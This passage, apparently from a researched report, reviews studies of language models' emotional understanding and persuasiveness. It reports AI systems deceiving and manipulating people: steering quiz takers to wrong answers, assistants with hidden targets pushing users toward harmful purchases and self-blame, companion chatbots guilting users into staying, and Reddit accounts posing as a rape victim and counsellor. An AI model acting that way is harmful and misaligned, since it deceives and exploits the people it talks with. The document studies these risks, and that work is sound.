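Leaked questions probably don't explain the whole result. The Geneva questions on regulating one's own emotions are under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of them, yet the models were 30 points ahead on that test, one of their two biggest leads. Copyrighted material can still get into training data, so the models may have seen these questions too.

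Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Other people compared the new scenarios with the old ones and found no close match for 88% of the new ones. When 467 people took both an original test and its new version, the two versions were equally hard on average, and scores on them correlated 0.46. ChatGPT-4 could not have written such tests if it had only memorised the old answers.

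The new tests varied in quality, though. People answered 93% of the new emotion management questions correctly, compared with 69% of the original ones, so the new version was too easy to distinguish between people of different ability. The new test of understanding emotions had a reliability of only 0.11. ChatGPT-4 had also answered the original questions first, and the researchers had corrected its mistakes.

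Even if no question had ever leaked, models could still have learned many of the right answers, because psychologists' theories determine them and appear throughout the textbooks, articles and advice columns that models learn from. We might suspect that clever people guess what psychologists want to hear, but we can be fairly sure that models have read it. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model knows about emotion, but weaker evidence that it can use that knowledge skilfully.

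That knowledge could still be useful to a manipulator. Someone who learned from books what frightens people or makes them feel guilty may use that knowledge as effectively as someone who learned it from experience. But they have to notice when it applies, and multiple-choice questions don't test this because they already point out the relevant situation.

### What people leave unsaid

The story of Sally and her marble is a poor test of a language model because it has been famous since 1985 and must appear many times in the training text. Researchers have therefore tried harder tests of theory of mind, whose results Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. Models have matched adults on stories about what one person believes another believes, including stories with several layers of such beliefs. They have been less reliable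 with social blunders and indirect remarks, where the meaning depends on something the speaker doesn't say.

Lv and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models with their own test, called FACET. It has 480 items, each in Chinese and English, and they gave it to nine models from 2025. In 300 of the items there is a right answer. Models have to:

- name an emotion that someone expresses openly
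- name an emotion that someone hides
- predict how a person will feel in a situation
- choose the most suitable response to a social dilemma
- judge how serious a suicidal crisis is

In one item on hidden emotions, Mary discovers that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He claims he was only clearing his phone's memory. Mary is angry, but she words her reply as an offer, saying that he and his ex seem to be chatting so happily and asking whether he would like her to keep out of the way.

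All nine models did worse with hidden emotions than with open ones. In Chinese, GPT-5 got 67% of the open emotions right and 58% of the hidden ones. In English, it got 60% of the open emotions right and 32% of the hidden ones, and no model got more than 38% of the hidden ones right.

Those English scores probably understate the models' ability. Models had to choose from 62 emotions, including annoyance, irritability, anger, resentment, grievance, aversion and dissatisfaction, and only an exact match counted. Lv and colleagues describe a typical error in which models chose "grievance" for a man whose senior colleague had dismissed his proposal, while the experts had chosen aversion or dissatisfaction. Many people might also choose grievance, and it may not be wrong. The researchers also picked the 62 emotions to suit how people express feelings in Chinese. They checked their translations carefully,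 but English speakers might still divide up the emotions differently.

### Reading feelings and talking about them

FACET's remaining 180 items test conversation. A person describes a problem, such as a husband who forgot their anniversary, and the model writes a reply. A judge compares two models' replies and decides which is better at matching the person's mood, showing empathy, drawing out their feelings, helping them cope, or sounding natural. Each model gets a rating, like a chess player's, that rises when it wins and falls when it loses.

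GPT-5 was second at the tests with right answers in both languages. In conversation, it was last in Chinese and next to last in English. The full rankings, by overall score, were:

| Model | Chinese tests | Chinese conversation | English tests | English conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
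| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

A rank correlation measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

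In Chinese, GPT-5's ranks differ by 7, so its squared difference is 49. The squared differences for all nine models add up to 156, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 156) ÷ (9 × 80) = −0.30. In English, the sum is 158 and the correlation is −0.32.

The models that were better at recognising and reasoning about emotion scored slightly worse in conversation. But with only nine models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.7 to be statistically significant, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.45. Leaving out GPT-5 weakens the two correlations to −0.14 and −0.24. These results are not good evidence that understanding feelings makes a model worse at talking about them, but a very strong positive relationship between the two skills, like the 0.97 for EQ-Bench, looks unlikely.

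The average over five tests also hides a difference between them. Choosing the best response to a social dilemma had a positive rank correlation with conversation, of 0.67 in Chinese and 0.54 in English. This may be a fluke, since the test was singled out from five after the results were known and neither correlation is quite significant. A positive correlation would still make sense, because knowing what to say to a suspicious bride the day before her wedding, as one of the dilemmas requires, is closer to comforting someone than naming their emotion is.

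Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional skills don't rise uniformly with general intelligence or model size. FACET alone can't establish this, because it contains no tests of mathematics or general knowledge. The two models that did best on its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were among the most capable general models of their time, which fits Paech's finding that more capable models understand emotion better. But models don't seem to reliably apply that understanding in conversation.

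### Who judged the conversations?

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models being tested. Lv and colleagues chose it after comparing several models' judgments with those of three psychological experts, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 agreed with the experts slightly more overall (0.67 against 0.64), but Gemini agreed with them more about which replies sounded natural (0.57 against 0.43), and its agreement varied least across the five qualities.

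The researchers hid the models' names and had Gemini judge each pair in both orders. Gemini might still have recognised and preferred its own style, but if so, this didn't help it much, since it came third in Chinese and seventh in English.

The instructions to the judge probably mattered more. Experts based them on counselling principles, so they reward open questions and everyday language and penalise stock phrases, lists and long replies. An English reply of more than 300 words had to be clearly better than a shorter one to tie with it. GPT-5 tended to acknowledge the person's feelings briefly and then offer a structured set of options. It won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, excluding ties.

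In English, GPT-5 came second at helping people cope but last at both matching their mood and sounding natural. As with the MSCEIT's questions about managing emotions, the best reply depends on what the person wants. Someone whose father needs risky heart surgery may want a warm sentence or two, or a list of questions for the surgeon.

Nobody who was upset rated the replies. Most of the conversations were only one reply long, too short for a model to misjudge someone's mood and recover, or to build trust over several weeks. FACET therefore measures how closely a single message follows good counselling practice, as judged by an AI that agrees moderately well with experts. That is useful to know, but it doesn't measure whether people feel better afterwards.

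### Trained to sound warm

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by rewarding the kinds of replies people prefer. Lv and colleagues suspect this teaches models the phrases of empathy without the reasoning behind them. The judge gave lower ratings to replies full of lines such as "I understand how you feel", so at least such lines didn't easily inflate the ratings.

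Differences in this later training could explain why a model's rank in conversation is so weakly related to its rank on the tests. One company may want a model that sounds like a close friend, while another wants one that solves problems. But Lv and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of training for warmth, because they compared finished models from different companies, and those models also differ in size, data and much else.

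An experiment could test whether training a model to be warm also improves its understanding of emotion. Researchers would train one copy of a model on warm conversations and another on something unrelated, such as programming, then give both the same tests. If the first copy became more pleasant to talk to but no better at spotting hidden anger, warmth would be largely a matter of style. If it improved at both, learning to comfort people would also teach a model something about them.

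Kimi K2's results suggest that a model can be good at conversation without being good at recognising hidden emotions. It ranked first or second in conversation in both languages, but eighth out of nine in Chinese and last in English at recognising hidden emotions. A person might feel deeply understood by a model that is worse than its rivals at telling when they are hiding something. If feeling understood is enough to win their trust, a model could influence them without much insight into what they feel.

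The rankings will soon be out of date. Developers have released much stronger models since 2025, and a company that learns its chatbot sounds cold can change the tone in the next update. How well a model understands people probably depends more on its size and general ability, which are harder to change.

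## 2024 to 2026: What makes AI persuasive in experiments

Larger language models tend to understand emotion better than smaller ones. If that understanding makes a model persuasive, larger models should be better at changing minds, and so should models that know something about the person they are talking to. In experiments with tens of thousands of people, model size and personal information helped, but only a little. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts usually helped more.

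### Size, training and instructions

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged about nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message by the same model.

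The researchers measured how much several changes added to a model's effect, in percentage points:

| Change | Added effect | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Picking replies in the same way (companies' own models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.26 | 7.3 |
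| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The first row measures a model's size by computation. Among models that the researchers had finished training in the same way, each tenfold increase in size gave a clear benefit of 1.83 points. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had finished training by their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size. Based on the table, a model would need more than 100 times as much computation to gain 3.5 points from size alone.

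Larger models were more persuasive, which fits the idea that understanding people makes a model persuasive, but they also have more factual knowledge and write better. The results for picking replies fit that idea less well. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring reply. This made a small model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model probably understands emotion less well than GPT-4o, although the researchers didn't test this in either model. The model that picked the replies must have learned something about what changes people's minds, but not necessarily anything about what they feel.

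The instructions provide a more direct comparison. Each model received one of eight at random, including a basic one that read only "Be as persuasive as you can". The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing (arguing from the other person's values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judging) both did worse than the basic instruction, even though they seem to require more insight into the listener. Human canvassers have used deep canvassing successfully, so the models may have been bad at it.

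### Knowing who you are talking to

Personal information added less than one point in every version that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. In the simplest version, the model saw the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers also used details such as age, gender and party in training.

Other studies have had mixed results on how much such information helps. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal information, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. If the human would succeed half the time, GPT-4 would succeed about 64% of the time. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations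 raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so misjudging someone may be worse than not personalising the appeal.

Knowing someone's age and party is also different from noticing that they are getting annoyed. Models given no personal information could still read everything people wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure the value of some background details, not of understanding the person.

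### World champions and professional canvassers

AI can out-persuade people who are very good at persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy issues with a human or an AI, without knowing which. All the AI models were instructed to supply information, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

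| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The 87 tournament performers came from a field of 1,154, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Yet in the first two experiments, no human persuader's estimated effect was above the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9, for a debater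 after coaching.

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any stage of their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

### What happened when the AI slowed down

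The debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues included a version of the AI that averaged 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before replying. This version was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

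Speed and length therefore explain most or all of the AI's lead over the best debaters. The researchers changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which matters more. Testing an AI that sent 294-word messages after a long wait would help separate the two effects. Quick thinkers also seem more charismatic to their friends, but the AI's speed may have helped by letting it say more in the time available. The chat platform may have exaggerated the AI's advantage, because it blocked pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply.

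Even the slowed-down AI was about twice as persuasive as random members of the public. Speed and length can't explain that, so the AI must also have been good at choosing what to say. This fits an earlier result from *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which an older model, Llama 3.1, won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against experienced human debaters. Judges rated it clearer and more confident than the humans, but about equally convincing.

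### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it made more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was just as strong among the human groups alone. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, humans and AI no longer clearly differed in persuasiveness.

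The 89% describes averages for 13 groups, so it doesn't mean that counting claims would predict how far a particular person's opinion will move. It is also a correlation, and groups that made more claims differed in other ways, such as how much they wrote. However, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

The number of claims does not seem to fully explain persuasiveness. Coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. Each of the debaters' claims was evidently more effective, perhaps because they chose claims that suited the person or explained them better.

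The other calculation uses the 2025 experiments, in which each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Picking the most promising replies added 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, so it should have added about 0.35 points of persuasion. It added 2.32 points. Something else about the chosen replies must have helped, unless the extra claims were unusually good.

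People's ratings of their partners also support more than one interpretation. When the AI slowed down, its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. But people also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, and enjoyed the conversation less. A longer reply has more room both for facts and for acknowledging what someone has said.

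The human persuaders provide the best evidence in these experiments against an advantage for emotional skill. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, so if less skilled persuaders tended to prefer stories, their lack of skill could have hidden a real advantage of storytelling. The 2025 experiments avoid this problem for AI because the researchers randomly assigned its instructions.

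### The claims don't have to be true

AI that persuades people with information rather than by playing on their feelings can still mislead them, because the information is often wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study.

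The false claims don't seem to make AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than with the usual instructions to supply facts. But falsehoods didn't make it much less persuasive either. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). If manipulation includes influencing people by deceiving them, a system could manipulate people this way without any insight into their emotions.

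Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested deception directly, using a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Their partner, a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly:

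| Partner | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than humans did when it argued for the truth. When it argued for wrong answers, it lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, twice as much as humans did. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the AI was clearly better than humans only at deceiving people.

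Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of humans at getting people to choose its answer, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. Nearly all the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. For human persuaders, the rate barely fell in the same situation. People apparently learned to distrust the AI, which is a serious handicap for a manipulator who needs to deal with the same person again. They may find this harder to learn in ordinary life, where they often never discover the right answer.

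Liu and colleagues suspect that confident language helped Claude, because it used more words like "completely" and "totally". This accounted for about 1.5 points of its overall 7.6-point lead. Confident language probably doesn't explain AI persuasiveness in general, since the AI models in the 2026 experiments used fewer such words than their human rivals and still won.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

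Facts work less well for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. In the larger of two experiments, with 9,950 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The models used eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but raised the share who signed the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to sign raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7.

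One of the eight strategies used vivid images to arouse empathy and moral outrage. It raised signing by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so emotional appeals worked but did not stand out. They require little understanding of the individual, since a description of a suffering animal upsets most people.

Across the eight strategies, the effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.18). In the other experiment, which compared 15 combinations of models and instructions, the correlation was 0.05. With so few strategies and combinations, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the lack of a strong one makes sense, because attitudes changed most among people who did not yet support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it and needed prompting more than persuasion.

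In the fourth experiment on expert persuaders, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI again relied on information, but this time it was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve rather than give general facts about the problem.

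People rated the AI higher than the canvassers for empathy, for being enjoyable to talk to and for stirring their emotions. This is the best sign in these experiments that emotional skill might have contributed. But people rated the AI higher on every other measure too, including arguments, information and help with making a plan. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone who has just been persuaded may rate their partner highly in every respect.

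*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) shows why such ratings can mislead. It compared eight versions of a fundraising chatbot with different personalities, such as optimistic or pessimistic. Which version people talked to made no significant difference to whether they donated, but people who felt more empathy during the conversation gave more. Some people may be both more easily moved and more generous, whatever the chatbot does.

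### Five to ten months later

Most of the persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their first three expert experiments after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 rated the same issues again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children.

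In the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Together, the two results suggest that opinions drift back gradually over several months. The small remaining effect shows that at least some people were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

A brief shift can still matter if it comes the day before an election or a bank transfer. People also talk with chatbots repeatedly, which might renew the effect, though *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that repetition may not be enough. Everyone in the expert experiments was talking with a stranger, so the results can't show how an AI would compare with a friend or a family doctor.

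### Persuasion without reading people

None of the large experiments varied a model's emotional understanding while keeping everything else the same. The AI that beat the debaters had instructions to supply information, so unsurprisingly, information explains much of its success. All the models could probably understand the basic emotional content of what people wrote. A chatbot that failed to notice someone was grieving might persuade very few people, but nobody tested one like that.

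Some evidence suggests that warmth, at least, isn't essential. The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Rand told Nieman Lab that the model was very polite and built a lot of rapport, so the team told it to stop and just present the facts. It worked equally well, though he suspected that outright rudeness would have made it less persuasive. But a model can drop the friendly phrases and still understand why someone believes in a conspiracy theory.

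*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separated understanding from persuasion more directly. In its game, a persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target knew only some of the facts. Telling them nothing would fail, and so would telling them everything, because the full facts favoured a different proposal. The persuader had to choose which facts to reveal based on what the target already knew and wanted. Sometimes the persuader could see this information, and sometimes they had to ask for it.

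Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows how often each succeeded:

| Target | o3, had to ask | Humans, had to ask | o3, could see | Humans, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strictly rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

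o3 failed against the program almost every time it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders did and revealed facts more freely. With real people as targets, the same approach worked at least as well as that of human persuaders, even though o3 asked hardly any questions. People often volunteered what they wanted, and they may also have responded to arguments that would not have worked on the program.

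So a model can be bad at finding out what is in someone's mind and still be good at changing it. This weakens the last step of the four-step argument, that AI will be good at manipulating people *because* it understands them. It doesn't weaken the conclusion, since the AI persuaded people anyway.

The final row of the table also suggests that understanding people could make AI more persuasive. When o3 could see what people with their own views knew and cared about, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%. This gain was much bigger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found from personal information, perhaps because o3 saw exactly what the person's decision depended on. But the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the gain was no longer statistically significant when Moore and colleagues included games they had originally excluded. If the gain holds up, a model that learned to ask good questions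 might become considerably more persuasive than o3 was.

A small experiment in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a model better information about someone's feelings. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. People moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

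Wei and colleagues did not check whether the model's guesses about people's feelings were right. They also added the measurements and the instructions together, so either could have caused the difference. When the model had both, it asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which may have been more persuasive whatever the person was feeling.

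## 2025 to 2026: Emotional influence, and evidence from outside the laboratory

The AI models beat champion debaters mostly by supplying information. People who worry about manipulation often fear something more personal, such as a chatbot that notices someone's loneliness and exploits it. Since 2025, researchers have tested AI that tries to influence people through their feelings, and some have looked for AI influence outside short, paid experiments.

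### Advice with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people make three imaginary decisions with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included likely scams, products that cost more than the budget allowed, and subscriptions with fees that added up over time. The harmful ways to handle an emotional problem were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

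People rated the four options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. A neutral assistant was instructed to help the person. A manipulative assistant had a secret target, scoring 100 points if the person chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

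The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one:

| Assistant | Products: to harmful | Products: to good | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for products, with 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one.)

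In Sabour and colleagues' study, manipulation swayed people nearly as much about emotional problems as about purchases. Compared with the neutral assistant, it increased switching to harmful options by about 30 percentage points for emotional problems and 33 for products. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to sway about purchases, but people switched to harmful products fairly often even with the neutral assistant.

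Most people didn't seem to realise that the assistant was manipulating them. At least three quarters of those who talked with a manipulative assistant described it as helpful. Among people choosing products, 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, or 29% if the assistant had the list of tactics. Among those discussing emotional problems, fewer than 10% did.

The list of tactics didn't make the assistant more effective overall. When it had the list, it mostly chose pleasant tactics. In the emotional conversations, it tried to make the person feel good in 46% of its replies and guilty in only 5%.

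It is unclear whether the assistants had to understand the person to cause the harmful choices. All three assistants received the person's scores on a short personality test. The manipulative ones were also told to think about the person's beliefs, wishes, emotions and weaknesses before each reply. They had both these instructions and the hidden target, so either could have caused the harmful choices. Testing an assistant with the target but without the personality scores or these instructions would help to separate the effects.

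The set-up also left little emotion to exploit. People read a prepared description of someone else's problem and imagined it was their own, and nobody spent any money. The products had no brand names, so people had little to judge them by except a short description and the assistant's advice. Steering someone in that position may take no more insight than a salesperson needs to recommend the highest-commission product.

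### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of earlier chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12 to 23% of conversations. They were more likely to do so after longer conversations, so the most engaged users most often announce that they are leaving.

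The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were emotionally manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others begged the user to stay, pressed them to answer a question, or hinted at something they would miss. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, which shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way. It doesn't show that the other companies planned the behavior. The researchers talked with popular characters on some of the apps, and users create many of the characters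 on Character.ai, so some may be clingy because a user wrote them that way.

To see whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six fixed replies and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. On average, they stayed this long and sent this many more messages:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
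|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| A pretend grab of the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint about getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies drew more messages than the polite goodbye, and the hint drew about 15 times as many. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people wrote back to complain. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

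None of this required the chatbot to understand the individual. Everyone in a group got the same sentence, which the researchers had chosen before the conversation began. The system only needed to recognise a goodbye, which it could do with a list of common phrases. In a second experiment, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect didn't depend on much of a relationship.

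The hint, the most effective reply, was also one of the safest for a company. When another 1,137 people read the replies, the plea and the grab made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The hint did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A more perceptive chatbot might learn to avoid the replies that drive people away, but a company could also identify them by comparing how long its users stay.

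The harm in these experiments was small, since the hint kept people less than a minute and a half longer than a polite goodbye did. The effect could be larger on someone who uses a companion every night, or it could wear off after they had heard the hint a few times.

### False identities on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on Reddit users without their knowledge or consent. They used r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

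*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its early results, compares three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third was a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 replies and used an AI judge to pick the best.

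| Commenter | Comments that won a delta | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The personalised AI did better than 99% of regular users and 98% of those who had already won many deltas, but personal information contributed almost nothing. The 478 posts were divided among three versions, so the personalised version's lead of 1.2 percentage points amounts to about two posts. Background details also added little in the large British experiments. In both cases, the generic version could still read the person's own reasons.

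The comparison with humans is less reliable. The human figure includes quick comments by people who may not have tried very hard, while the AI always posted the best of 16 drafts. The team also dropped posts that users had deleted, leaving fewer than half of the original 1,061. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rate would look too high. A delta also doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

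Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Claims like these can win sympathy and make a comment seem to come from experience. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments, notes that studies rarely isolate how AI uses identity to gain authority. The Zurich experiment didn't isolate it either, so nobody knows how many deltas the AI would have won without lying. Still, pretending to be a victim is manipulation by any ordinary definition, and it takes little knowledge of the reader.

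The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users would stop trusting that they were talking with other people, which could ruin a forum that depends on honest argument.

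The Zurich team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that telling people would have made the study impossible. They had also checked every comment for harmful content, but evidently did not reject comments that used false identities.

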